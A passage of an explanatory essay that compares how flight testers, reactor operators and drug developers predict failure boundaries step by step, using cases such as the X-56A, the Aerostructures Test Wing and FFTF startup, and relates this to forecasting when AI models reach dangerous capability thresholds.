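# Predicting failure before it happens: flight, reactor and drug testing compared with AI capability forecasts

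## What it takes to predict how close a test is to failure

For some technologies, people can only find out what is safe by moving towards the conditions that cause failure. Flight testers call this envelope expansion, and drug developers call it dose escalation. Reactor operators do something similar each time they start a reactor. In all three fields, people raise one quantity in steps and predict the effect of each step before taking it. A good enough prediction lets them stop before the failure happens.

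Companies that train large AI models also move in steps, since each new model usually takes more training than the last. Some have said they will add stronger safeguards once a model could help cause severe harm. To have those safeguards ready in time, they would need roughly the same kind of prediction.

### The next airspeed, the next rod withdrawal, the next dose

In 2018 and 2019 NASA flew the X-56A, a small experimental aircraft with very flexible wings, up to and past the speed at which it would flutter. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear a structure apart; on this aircraft an automatic control system suppressed it. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team raised the airspeed by 10 knots at a time, and by 5 knots once they were within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each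 new speed they flicked the outer control surfaces for a quarter of a second and measured the damping, which is how quickly the wobble died away. They went on only if the damping ratio was above 0.04. They also fitted a curve to the data so far and extended it to predict the flutter speed. This prediction was far off when they had data only from low speeds, but it was right to within 1 knot once they were 10 knots short of flutter.

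A reactor operator withdraws control rods, which absorb neutrons, until the reactor reaches criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. Criticality is a reactor's normal working state, so the danger is in reaching it unexpectedly. In the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators calculate the conditions under which the reactor will become critical before they withdraw the rods. If it becomes critical with the rods too far in, they push the rods back to the bottom of the core, recalculate, add boron (another neutron absorber) and start again. Operators can also predict the effect of a single step. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a 1993 handbook from the US Department of Energy, gives the example of a shut-down reactor whose detectors register 42 neutrons a second. If the operator withdraws the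 rods far enough to halve the remaining distance to criticality, the count should settle at 83.

*First-Time-in-Human Study and Prediction of Early Bactericidal Activity for GSK3036656* (Tenero, Derimanov and colleagues, 2019) reports the third case, a trial of a tuberculosis drug from GlaxoSmithKline. After six healthy volunteers took 5 mg, the team fitted a model to the drug levels in the volunteers' blood. They used it to simulate 100 trials of six people at each of several higher doses and count how often anyone exceeded exposure limits that the company had set with animal studies in mind. At 15 mg and 25 mg nobody did. Someone exceeded the limit on peak concentration in 7% of the simulated trials at 30 mg and in 23% at 35 mg. The team's rule allowed a dose if the chance of exceeding a limit was 10% or less, and they chose 15 mg, well within the rule. This kind of forecast is standard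 practice in Europe. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, a company should estimate the exposure at every planned dose and set a maximum exposure before the trial begins.

### Control variables, boundaries, warnings and margins

Four terms describe what these cases have in common. The *control variable* is the quantity that testers raise step by step. The *failure boundary* is the value of the control variable at which the system becomes dangerous. A *warning measurement* is one that testers can take at safe values and that changes in a known way as the failure boundary gets nearer. The *safety margin* is the gap between the highest value testers permit and the predicted failure boundary.

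| | Flight testing | Reactor startup | First doses in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variable | Airspeed | Control rod withdrawal | Dose |
| Failure boundary | Speed at which flutter begins | Rod position at which the reactor becomes critical | Dose at which serious harm begins |
| Warning measurement | Damping | Neutron count rate | Drug level in the blood, early bodily signs |

Drug testing fits this pattern least well. A dose that one volunteer tolerates may harm another, so harm begins over a range of doses rather than at a single one.

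### Mechanistic models, fitted curves and extrapolation

There are two ways to predict where a boundary lies. A *mechanistic model* predicts it from the causes of the failure. The reactor forecast is an example, since the figure of 83 follows from how many new neutrons each generation of neutrons produces. A *fitted curve* extends the pattern in past results without modeling what caused it, as when engineers plot damping against airspeed and extend the line to where damping reaches zero.

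Many working methods combine theory with measurement. Before the X-56A flew to flutter, engineers had a physics-based model of it with 325 variables, which predicted that the pitching of the whole aircraft would combine with the bending of its wings. To predict the flutter speed, the team used a formula from the theory of two interacting vibrations to calculate the quantity to track from flight measurements, then extended a fitted curve.

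*Extrapolation* means predicting outside the range that anyone has measured, and both kinds of model do it. It is safe only while the same causes operate. If someone heats a pan of water from 20°C to 90°C and records the temperature each minute, the readings will form a steady upward line. Extending that line a few minutes gives 110°C, but the water boils at about 100°C and gets no hotter. The earlier readings show no sign of this change. A mechanistic model that includes boiling predicts it correctly, but such a model can still fail if it omits a relevant cause.

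The tuberculosis trial had a mild version of this problem. The team built its model from single doses, then used it for volunteers who took the drug every day for two weeks, during which the drug accumulates in the body. The model predicted a 10% chance that, at 15 mg a day, at least one person in a group of eight would pass the limit on daily exposure. Three of the eight passed it, by up to 20%. If the 10% figure were right and the eight people's risks were independent, three would pass the limit in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The model had already predicted slightly too little exposure at 5 mg a day, but the team had judged the gap small enough to continue without refitting the model. None of the three reported any ill effects, which gives some support for having set the limit cautiously.

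Reactor engineers treat the range of past experience as a formal condition. In its standard on startup tests, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) assumes that a core will operate within the historical record of its own plant or of sister plants. After a major change, such as a new fuel design, engineers should review whether they need more tests.

### Five questions to ask of any prediction

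The same five questions apply to an aircraft, a reactor, a drug or an AI model.

1. Is the failure named in advance? The X-56A team knew which form of flutter to expect, and so they knew which vibrations to watch. A general sense that something may go wrong at high speed would not have told them where to put the sensors.

2. Is there a control variable that determines it? Other conditions nearly always matter a little. The X-56A began to flutter at about 111 knots with little fuel on board and at about 114 knots with a fuller tank. What matters is that, once testers hold the other conditions fixed or correct for them, one value of the control variable marks the boundary. For a reactor at a given temperature, boron level and time since shutdown, and with the rods moving in their normal sequence, there is only one critical rod position.

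3. Does a warning measurement move before failure? Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, explains why flutter tests remain hazardous: crews still have to fly close to the flutter speed before the signs appear, and a structure can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Testers also have to disturb the system hard enough to get a true reading. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 passed its flutter test and later shook violently in rough weather, which had excited the structure harder than the test did. Sometimes a substitute will do. In one animal species the tuberculosis drug had caused heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in people, but only at concentrations that also changed heart rate and blood pressure. The company therefore wrote those two signs into its rules for stopping.

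4. Has anyone checked the prediction against real failures? This is rarer than it sounds, because a well-run test programme avoids failure and so never learns where the boundary really was. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, got round this with a small test wing, which an F-15 fighter carried to higher and higher speeds until flutter destroyed it at about 460 knots. With the true answer known, Lind could score five methods. The four that relied on flight data alone were inaccurate at low speeds and improved as the wing neared flutter. The one that also used a physical model gave a flutter speed that was too low from beginning to end. That is an error on the safe side, but it did not shrink as data came in.

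5. Is the error known well enough to size a margin? A prediction with no error attached gives testers a number, but no way of deciding how close to it they may go.

The smaller the error in a model's predictions, the closer an operator can go to the predicted point of failure. Suppose a model predicts that a machine will fail at 100 units, and its predictions have never been wrong by more than 10%. The machine could fail at as little as 90, so the operator has to stay below that. If the error had never exceeded 2%, the operator could go to just under 98. If the machine is at 80 and moves in steps of 5, the operator can take one more step with the 10% error, to 85, or three with the 2% error, to 95.

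This assumes the error never exceeds the stated amount, which is optimistic. If 10 units is only a typical error (one standard deviation of a bell curve), the true boundary lies below 90 about one time in six. An operator who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of crossing it then has to stop at about 69, or at about 94 if the typical error is 2 units. The less risk the operator accepts, the earlier a poor prediction forces them to stop.

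*Flutterometer* (Lind and Brenner, 2000) turns this reasoning into a method for aircraft. The method uses a family of models, for instance every version of the aircraft whose stiffness is within 10% of the best estimate. It calculates how much further each version could be pushed before it flutters, and keeps the smallest answer. The resulting margin already allows for error in the model, provided that the real aircraft belongs to the family. EMA applies the same reasoning to the size of dose increases, which should depend on how steeply harm rises with dose and on how uncertain that relationship is.

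### How developers train and test AI models

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a review by 96 experts, uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Most of these systems are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

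*Pretraining* comes first and usually takes most of the computation. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens of text. At each point the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the right token would have been more probable. The *pretraining loss* is the average error, calculated as the mean negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Some papers call the same quantity log-perplexity. The network acquires abilities such as translating and writing code because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in, and the loss does not show which ones it has acquired.

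*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers choose the amount of compute before training starts and have raised it greatly over time, so it is the obvious candidate for a control variable. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss to compute, model size and data.

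A model fresh from pretraining continues text and is not much use as an assistant. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Post-training can change what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss. Abilities can grow even after training ends, if developers give the model tools or more computing time for each problem. Extra computing time partly explains the results of OpenAI's model o3, which appeared in December 2024, just after the *International AI Safety Report* was written. Bengio added a note that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach.

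That test was a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks exist for competition mathematics, software engineering and many other skills. Developers can measure a benchmark score only for a model that already exists, so they have to predict the score of one that nobody has trained yet.

Developers use *dangerous capability* to mean an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted on its own. The usual examples are advanced hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. A *capability threshold* is the level of such an ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. It differs from an aircraft's flutter speed in two ways. First, passing the threshold does not in itself break the model or hurt anyone, because the harm depends on who uses the model, what it does and which safeguards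 are in place. Second, the threshold is a level of ability, whereas the flutter speed is a value of airspeed, which the pilot controls. To mark the threshold on a scale of training compute, a developer would have to know how much training, and what kind, brings a model to that level.

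## Aircraft flutter: predicting the speed at which a structure becomes unstable

A wing has several natural ways of vibrating, called modes, each with its own frequency. In a bending mode the tip moves up and down, and in a torsion mode the wing twists along its length. In still air the two modes barely affect each other, and both die away as friction in the structure uses up their energy.

In flight, the air links the wing's bending and twisting modes. When the wing twists nose-up, it gets more lift, which bends it upwards. When it moves up or down, the air meets it at a different angle, which changes the twisting force. These forces grow with *dynamic pressure*, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed. As dynamic pressure rises, the frequencies of the two modes usually move towards each other, and the modes can combine into a single motion. If the wing twists nose-up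 while rising and nose-down while falling, the air pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

Flutter begins at the airspeed where the air supplies as much energy to a vibrating structure in each cycle as the vibration loses. Above that speed, each swing is larger than the last until the structure breaks or the swings become large enough to change the forces on it, which then hold the swings at a fixed size.

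Engineers measure damping to get warning of flutter, and usually express it as a ratio. A vibration with a damping ratio of 3% loses about 17% of its size in each cycle. At a ratio of zero, the vibration continues at the same size, and at a negative ratio it grows. The flutter speed is therefore the speed at which the damping of some mode reaches zero.

### From a computer model to the first flights

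Engineers calculate a flutter speed before the aircraft flies. They divide the structure into small elements of known mass and stiffness, add a model of the air forces, and arrive at an equation of this form:

M ü + C u̇ + K u = q A(u, u̇, ü)

Here u is the displacement of each part of the structure, and the dots mark its velocity and acceleration. M, C and K are the structure's mass, damping and stiffness, q is the dynamic pressure, and A gives the air forces per unit of dynamic pressure. Engineers solve the equation at a series of airspeeds to find the frequency and damping of every mode. The computed flutter speed is the lowest speed at which any mode's damping reaches zero.

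Engineers next run a ground vibration test. They place the finished aircraft on soft supports, shake it, and measure its actual vibration modes. They then correct the model where it differs from the measurements.

Testing can reveal large errors in a computer model's predictions of both the speed and the form of flutter. *Flutter Flight Testing* (Soal, Schwochow and colleagues, 2024) describes a 70 kg drone with a 7-meter wingspan and a flexible wing that would flutter at a speed the drone could reach. The first model predicted flutter at 46 m/s, with the left and right wings moving in opposite directions. A model that used the vibration modes measured in the ground test, with some adjustments after early flights, predicted flutter at 56 m/s with the wings moving together. A further update changed the predicted speed to 52 m/s.

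For large aircraft, regulators require a margin on the computed flutter speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), explains the current rule. Designers choose a dive speed, the highest speed the aircraft should ever reach, and the aircraft must be free of flutter at all speeds up to 15% above it. The 15% applies to *equivalent airspeed*, which is corrected for air density so that a given value always means the same dynamic pressure. Because dynamic pressure depends on the square of the speed, the margin is 32% in dynamic pressure.

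Test pilots fly no faster than the dive speed, so engineers rely on calculation, sometimes supported by wind tunnel models, to show that the aircraft is stable in the 15% band above it. In one accepted calculation, they leave out the structure's own damping. No significant mode may then become unstable below the dive speed, and any instability in the 15% band must be small enough that a structural damping ratio of 1.5% would cancel it.

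The same 15% margin applies to every large aircraft in normal condition, however accurate its model. US rules of the 1940s used 20%, and the British rule for gliders, the CAA's *CS 22.629 Flutter*, still specifies calculations up to 1.2 times the dive speed. To allow for a weak model, the FAA asks engineers to vary the quantities they are least sure of, such as the stiffness of a control surface, and see how much the flutter speed changes. If it changes a lot, they may need more tests.

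The margin also has to cover changes that happen after testing. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists a missing pin in an aileron, worn and poorly lubricated parts, loose joints and damaged dampers among the causes of aeroelastic incidents. Faults like these alter a structure's mass, stiffness or damping, which can change its flutter speed.

In flight tests such as those of the X-56A, testers start well below the predicted flutter speed and measure the damping at each test point before going faster. The FAA wants them to find a clear trend of damping against speed or, if they cannot, to fly enough test points to be confident that nothing is getting worse. The FAA sets no minimum damping for these flights, but *Safe Flutter Determination for Wings Undergoing Large Deflections* (de Boer, Karpel and Sodja, 2023) gives 3% damping as the usual point at which testers stop.

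### Extending the damping curve

The most common way to predict flutter from flight data is to plot damping against airspeed and extend the curve to the speed where damping reaches zero. Soal and colleagues flew the drone at 44 to 52 m/s in steps of 2 m/s, then in steps of 1 m/s up to 54 m/s. Over that range, the damping of the wing's torsion mode fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. A straight line through those two values falls by 0.29 percentage points per m/s and reaches zero at 55.4 m/s. From the damping data, the team estimated a flutter speed of 56 to 58 m/s.

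They later flew the drone towards that speed without the automatic system that could suppress flutter. As it approached 56 m/s, the wings began to swing violently and suffered structural damage. This agrees well with the forecast, though turbulence made the airspeed vary by more than 3 m/s, so the exact speed at which the drone became unstable is unknown. The computer model's 52 m/s was slightly too low, since the drone had already flown at 54 m/s with its damping still above zero.

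The forecast was good because the last measurement was so close to flutter. If the engineers had read the damping at 54 m/s as 0.7% instead of 0.4%, the line would have reached zero at 56.7 m/s, an error of 1.3 m/s. Now suppose they had measured only at 44 and 46 m/s and made the same 0.3-point error in the second measurement, reading 3.0% instead of 2.7%. They would have predicted flutter at about 68 m/s, an error more than nine times as large.

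Errors of this kind are common because sensors on an aircraft in flight pick up a lot of noise, and damping is harder to measure than frequency. This example also assumes that damping falls in a straight line. In practice, Lind and others fit a curve, which needs at least three good measurements and can bend the wrong way if one of them is poor.

### Why flutter can come without warning

A bigger problem is that damping may not fall at all until the aircraft is almost at the flutter speed. A simplified wing shows how this happens. Suppose it bends at 3 cycles per second (Hz) and twists at 5 Hz in still air, and that friction halves any vibration in 1.3 seconds. Suppose also that the air does nothing except link the two modes, with a strength that rises with dynamic pressure. If the strength is such that the two frequencies meet at 100 knots, their squares at a speed of V knots are

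f² = 17 ± √(64 − p²), where p = 8 × (V/100)²

| Airspeed (knots) | Lower frequency (Hz) | Higher frequency (Hz) | Time for a vibration to halve (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 3.17 | 4.90 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 3.51 | 4.66 | 1.3 |
| 99 | 3.93 | 4.31 | 1.3 |

At 101 knots, vibrations on this wing double in size about every second. An engineer who tracked only the rate of decay would have seen no change up to 99 knots, and could not have predicted flutter at any speed by fitting a curve to those readings.

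Real air also adds damping, so real wings are seldom this extreme. But Lind and Brenner describe the same danger as *explosive flutter*, a sudden loss of stability between one test point and the next after a small change in flight conditions. More test points at low speed do not help much, because they all lie on the flat part of the curve. Testers have to take small steps near the predicted boundary, and they need something besides the low-speed data to predict where it is.

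### Three alternatives that use flight data alone

In the simplified wing the frequencies do change from the start. The *flutter margin*, a method that Zimmerman and Weissenburger published in 1964, makes use of this. Engineers measure the frequencies of the two modes, ω₁ and ω₂, and their rates of growth, β₁ and β₂, which are negative while the wing is stable. They combine them into a single number:

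F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂ [(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₁ + β₂)/2)²] − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₁ + β₂)/2)²]²

The formula comes from a standard mathematical test of whether a system with two modes is stable. F is positive while the wing is stable and reaches zero when either mode loses its damping. While both rates are small and the frequencies well apart, it is close to a simpler expression:

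F ≈ β₁β₂ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² / (β₁ + β₂)²

F therefore depends on the gap between the frequencies as well as on the damping. The gap usually begins to close long before the damping collapses, so F tends to decline more smoothly than the damping does. Under the theory's assumptions, F is a quadratic function of dynamic pressure, so engineers know what shape of curve to fit.

On the simplified wing this works very well. Both modes decay at the same rate, so F is almost proportional to the square of (f₂² − f₁²). That square is 240 at 50 knots and 195 at 70 knots. In this case it falls linearly with the square of dynamic pressure, and extending the line through those two readings to zero predicts flutter at 100 knots, 30 knots above the faster reading. But the method needs accurate frequencies. If the engineer reads the higher frequency at 70 knots 1% too high, the prediction becomes 109 knots. Lind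 and Brenner add that the basic method assumes only two modes take part and that testers can observe both, which is often untrue of a real aircraft.

Testers can use the *envelope function* to predict flutter speed without calculating damping. They give the structure a brief push and draw the outline of the vibration that follows. They then find the outline's average position in time, t̄, within a recording of fixed length. When the vibration dies away quickly, most of the outline lies near the start and t̄ is small. A vibration that does not die away has a flat outline, which puts t̄ exactly halfway through the recording. Testers plot 1/t̄ against airspeed and extend the curve to find the speed at which the outline would be flat.

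*Autoregressive* methods use the vibrations caused by turbulence, so engineers don't need to shake the aircraft deliberately. Engineers fit a model in which each sensor reading is a weighted sum of the previous few readings plus random disturbances. They use the weights to calculate the factor by which vibration in each of the two modes shrinks between readings. They then combine these factors into a margin that reaches zero when either factor reaches 1, and extrapolate the margin as a quadratic function of dynamic pressure. The weakness of these methods is that turbulence may barely excite the mode that matters.

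### Adding the worst error in the model

All of these methods need flight data that already show a trend. The *flutterometer* does not, because it starts from a family of physical models. For a stiffness K₀ that could be off by up to 10%, Lind and Brenner write K₀(1 + 0.1δ), where δ can be anything from −1 to 1, and they represent errors in damping, air forces and sensor readings in the same way. At each test point, the program compares the measured response with the range of responses the family allows. If the measurement falls outside that range, the program increases the allowed errors until the range includes it. The program's prediction is the lowest flutter speed of any model in the family.

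Lind and Brenner first tried this on a simulated F/A-18 fighter flying at 1.2 times the speed of sound. The simulated aircraft descended into denser air in steps that each raised the dynamic pressure by 100 pounds per square foot. They deliberately gave the program an inaccurate model, with 12% too much damping and a constant fuel load. The simulated aircraft did burn fuel, and as it grew lighter, the dynamic pressure at which it would flutter fell from 2,360 to 2,255 pounds per square foot over 20 minutes.

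Damping gave little sign of trouble until the 17th minute, when the aircraft was already close to flutter. The flutterometer raised its allowance for error in the damping from about 15% to 21%, and its predicted limit stayed below the true one throughout. This was a favorable test, because the researchers chose both the faults in the model and the kinds of error the program could allow for. They point out that the prediction is safe only for the aircraft as it was at the latest test point, because the program cannot allow for later changes.

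### The wing that flew until it broke

A fairer comparison came from the Aerostructures Test Wing, the small wing that flutter destroyed while it was mounted under an F-15. It had an 18-inch span and weighed 2.66 pounds. In March and April 2001 the team flew it to 21 test points, at speeds from Mach 0.50 to about Mach 0.83 and altitudes from 10,000 to 20,000 feet. At each point they recorded the wing's response to turbulence for 30 seconds, then shook it for 60 seconds with small electrically driven patches on its surface, sweeping the frequency from 5 to 35 Hz.

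The data were often poor. At six of the 21 points, the bending mode, which eventually became unstable, responded too weakly for anyone to measure its damping. Most of the poor data came from low speeds, where a good early forecast would have been most useful.

Lind first gave each method data from only a single Mach number, because the theory behind the methods assumes a constant Mach number. The results below are in feet per second of true airspeed, and a dash means that the method gave a negative or imaginary speed.

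| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Envelope function | Flutter margin | Autoregressive | Flutterometer | True flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 732 | – | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | 696 | – | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 837 | 843 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 884 | 870 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

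At Mach 0.80, every method predicted the flutter speed to within about 2%. The flutter margin was the closest, at 1 foot per second too low. Damping extrapolation, the envelope function and the autoregressive method all predicted speeds 11 to 15 feet per second too high. Overestimates are dangerous because a crew that trusted them would expect to be safe at speeds where the wing would break.

At lower Mach numbers, the four methods that rely on flight data alone were erratic. At Mach 0.65, three of them produced no estimate and the fourth was wrong by a factor of nearly four. A quadratic curve needs three good measurements, and at these speeds there were at most two. The flutterometer does not fit a curve, and its predictions were 8 to 19 feet per second too low in every row. The evidence for its accuracy at low Mach numbers is weaker than these errors suggest, because the wing fluttered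 only near Mach 0.8 and Lind estimated the other "true" speeds from a model and assumptions about how the wing would behave.

Lind then repeated the comparison in a way closer to how a test crew works. Each method received all the data up to the current test point, whatever the Mach number, and predicted the equivalent airspeed at which the wing would flutter at 10,000 feet. The correct speed was 460 knots.

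| Method | With data from below 350 knots | Once data from above 350 knots were available |
|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | Scattered, no usable trend | Close to 460 knots |
| Flutter margin | Scattered, no usable trend | Close to 460 knots |
| Envelope function | Scattered, no usable trend | Near 460 knots, with more variation |
| Autoregressive | Scattered, no usable trend | Near 460 knots, with more variation |
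| Flutterometer | About 405 knots after the first test point | Still about 405 knots |

The methods that use flight data alone thus became useful at about three-quarters of the flutter speed, and could hardly have done so sooner. Lind (2003), in *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*, reports that the damping of the bending mode showed no adverse trend until at least 375 knots. The frequencies gave no early warning either, because they did not clearly converge until the wing was very near flutter. The wing broke while the F-15 was accelerating from one test point to the next.

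Under the 15% rule, a large aircraft that would flutter at 460 knots could have a dive speed of at most 400 knots. If its damping behaved like this wing's, testers would see nothing unusual until the last 25 knots of the test flights. Until then, they would rely mainly on the computer model.

The flutterometer's prediction of 405 knots was 12% too low. This error was on the safe side, but under the same rule it would restrict the aircraft to an unnecessarily low dive speed of about 352 knots. The prediction was low partly because the model underestimated the flutter speed even before the program added an allowance for error, putting it at 445 knots at Mach 0.60. Lind had also set the program, as a precaution, to widen that allowance but never narrow it. The first test point produced an allowance large enough to cover all the later ones, so the prediction did not change after that.

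At one early test point, the program needed allowances of 73% for structural damping and 70% for the sensors, but only 4% for stiffness and 2% for air forces. The prediction was still useful because the flutter speed depended mostly on stiffness and air forces.

Lind advises combining the methods. A crew would use the flutterometer at low speed, when no other method works, and increase speed towards its predicted limit. As they neared that limit, they would rely more on the flight data, which should show a trend by then.

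### Attempts to predict flutter earlier

The obvious improvement is to use the flight data to correct the model as well as the allowance for error. *Reducing Conservatism in Flutterometer Predictions Using Volterra Modeling with Modal Parameter Estimation* (Lind and Mortagua, 2005) did this with the recordings from the same wing. It compared the model's frequencies and damping with the measured ones at each test point, and adjusted the model by the average of all the errors so far. Averaging let recurring errors change the model while limiting the effect of any error that appeared only once.

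The new predictions were within 10 knots of the true flutter speed from every test point, including the slowest. Lind and Mortagua also found that the shape of the bending mode changed in flight in a way the original model had not predicted, which likely explains the model's error. The result is impressive, but they designed the correction after the wing had broken, when they already knew the flutter speed was 460 knots. A correct prediction for a second structure, made before its flight, would be stronger evidence.

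In *A Co-Kriging-Based Flutter Boundary Prediction Method*, Chao, Wu and Yang (2026) write that damping extrapolation is still the most widespread approach, and that methods based on physical models see limited use because the models do not match real flight conditions closely enough. They propose estimating this mismatch. They run the uncorrected model at many combinations of Mach number and dynamic pressure, and a version corrected with flight data at the few combinations where they have measurements. They then use a statistical technique called co-Kriging to estimate how the difference between the two versions varies, and apply that estimate to conditions that nobody has flown.

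In preliminary results for one conventional aircraft, the technique was more accurate than either the model alone or damping extrapolation, but the conference abstract gives no error figures. The technique assumes that the mismatch keeps changing in the same way beyond the tested range. On the Aerostructures Test Wing, the model's error in the damping of the bending mode grew as the wing approached flutter.

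De Boer and colleagues try to avoid extrapolation altogether. They attach a small mass to the wing at a place where it delays flutter, so they can safely test the modified wing at speeds where the original would flutter. A shaker pushes on the mass while sensors record how it moves. From the force and the motion, they calculate a number, the gain, which is below 1 if the wing would be stable without the mass and above 1 if it would flutter. They can measure on both sides of 1 and interpolate to find the speed at which the original wing would start to flutter.

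They tested the method in a wind tunnel on a very flexible wing that could survive flutter. With the wing at 4 degrees to the airflow, they let it flutter and noted the speed at which the flutter stopped. The version that measures motion in one direction predicted a speed 8.2% below that, and the version that measures several directions predicted one 4.8% below. Both errors are on the safe side and smaller than the original flutterometer's 12%, but an aircraft would have to carry the mass and the shaker on its wing during the tests.

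## Reactor startup: predicting the point of criticality

A flutter test may give little warning until the aircraft is nearly at the flutter speed. Reactor operators have a better warning, because the number of neutrons in a shut-down reactor starts to rise long before the reactor becomes critical, and a simple formula relates the rise to how far the reactor still is from criticality.

### How a shut-down core multiplies neutrons

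When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases 2.47 neutrons on average. Some escape from the core, and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The rest cause new fissions. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and a chain reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical, and if k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows. Withdrawing the control rods raises k.

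A subcritical core still contains neutrons if something keeps supplying them. Operators usually put a small radioactive neutron source in the core, though in some reactors the fuel itself emits enough. TU Dresden's *Reactor Start-up Procedure* (2015), written for students at a university training reactor, works out what happens next. Suppose the source adds 100 neutrons in every generation and k is 0.9. The previous generation's 100 neutrons have left 90 descendants, the 100 before them have left 81, and so on. The total settles at 1,000. In general, the core multiplies the source by

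M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The neutron multiplication, M, is 20 when the multiplication factor, k, is 0.95, and 100 when k is 0.99. M rises without limit as k approaches 1, so it is hard to tell from a graph of M where the reactor will become critical. Operators instead plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and reaches zero at criticality.

Operators rarely know the strength of the source, which they would need to calculate M. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) gives the usual substitute, which is the count rate before the rods moved divided by the current count rate. This ratio is proportional to 1 − k, so it reaches zero at criticality, where k = 1.

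Operators have to wait after each step, because neutrons from many past generations contribute to the total. The wait is usually one or two minutes, and longer near criticality. If operators read the detector too soon, the count is too low and criticality seems further away than it is.

Operators also need enough neutrons for a reliable count. A reactor can become critical at very low power, where the counts fluctuate and the detectors have to respond slowly to average out the fluctuations. TU Dresden warns that an operator could then pass criticality without noticing. A strong enough neutron source prevents this.

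### A worked approach to criticality

In an example from DOE, the detector registers 50 neutrons per second before the operator moves the rods. The last column below shows where 1/M would reach zero on a straight line through each reading and the one before it.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M (relative to the start) | Predicted critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
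| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The first prediction is about 9 inches too high, and every later one is close to 13 inches. The first is probably too high because the first inches of withdrawal uncover only the edge of the core, where there are few neutrons to absorb, so k hardly changes. Random variation also matters more at the start. If the operator counted for 10 seconds at each position, the first two totals would be about 500 and 550, and each would typically vary by 22 or 23.

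Even with a sound formula, an early extrapolation can therefore dangerously overestimate the distance to criticality. The remedy is to take small steps and redo the estimate after each one. In *Critical and Subcritical Experiments Using the Training Nuclear Reactor*, a student exercise from Budapest, Zsolnay allows a step of only a third or a quarter of the predicted distance. If the rods are at 2 inches and the predicted critical position is 22, a one-third step would take them to just under 9 inches, 4 inches short of the true critical position. The reading there would lower the prediction to about 13 inches, and the next step would be about 1.5 inches.

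Operators can make a better early prediction by adjusting something that changes k more evenly. Brenciaglia's *Startup Physics Tests* describes the first startup of a CANDU, a Canadian reactor design that uses heavy water. Operators first dissolve far more boron in the water than they need to keep the reactor subcritical, then slowly filter it out. Because the boron is mixed throughout the core, k changes almost linearly with its concentration. The plot of 1/M should therefore be close to a straight line, so even the first few readings give a good estimate of the critical point.

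### When the detector is in the wrong place

The formula for M describes all the neutrons in the core, but a detector counts only those that reach it. Zsolnay writes the count rate as

N = cS/(1 − k)

where S is the strength of the source and c depends on the layout of the core and on the detector. Extrapolating 1/N to zero works only if c stays roughly constant. Adding fuel next to a detector can change c a great deal.

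The operators of the Fast Flux Test Facility, a sodium-cooled research reactor in Washington State, planned to load one third of the core at a time because the fuel-handling equipment was in three parts. The permanent detectors were in the shielding around the core. Mihalczo, Tillett and Selby (1976) rehearsed the plan on a mock-up by removing fuel in the reverse order. A detector at the center of the core tracked the changes very well, but the detectors in the shielding did not give a smooth curve, even after the team corrected for their changing sensitivity. The team concluded that operators should monitor the real startup from inside the core.

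The real startup used three temporary detectors near the center as well as the three in the shielding. *Initial Physics Measurements on FFTF* (Bennett, Daughtry and colleagues, 1980) reports count rates that show how badly the shield detectors' readings disagreed. The readings below are for the same core with its control rods inserted.

| Detector | Increase in count rate from 4 to 29 fuel assemblies | Increase from 29 to 50 |
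|---|---|---|
| Near center, top | 10.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Near center, bottom | 12.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Shield A | 11.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Shield B | 40 times | 1.7 times |
| Shield C | 6.2 times | 27 times |

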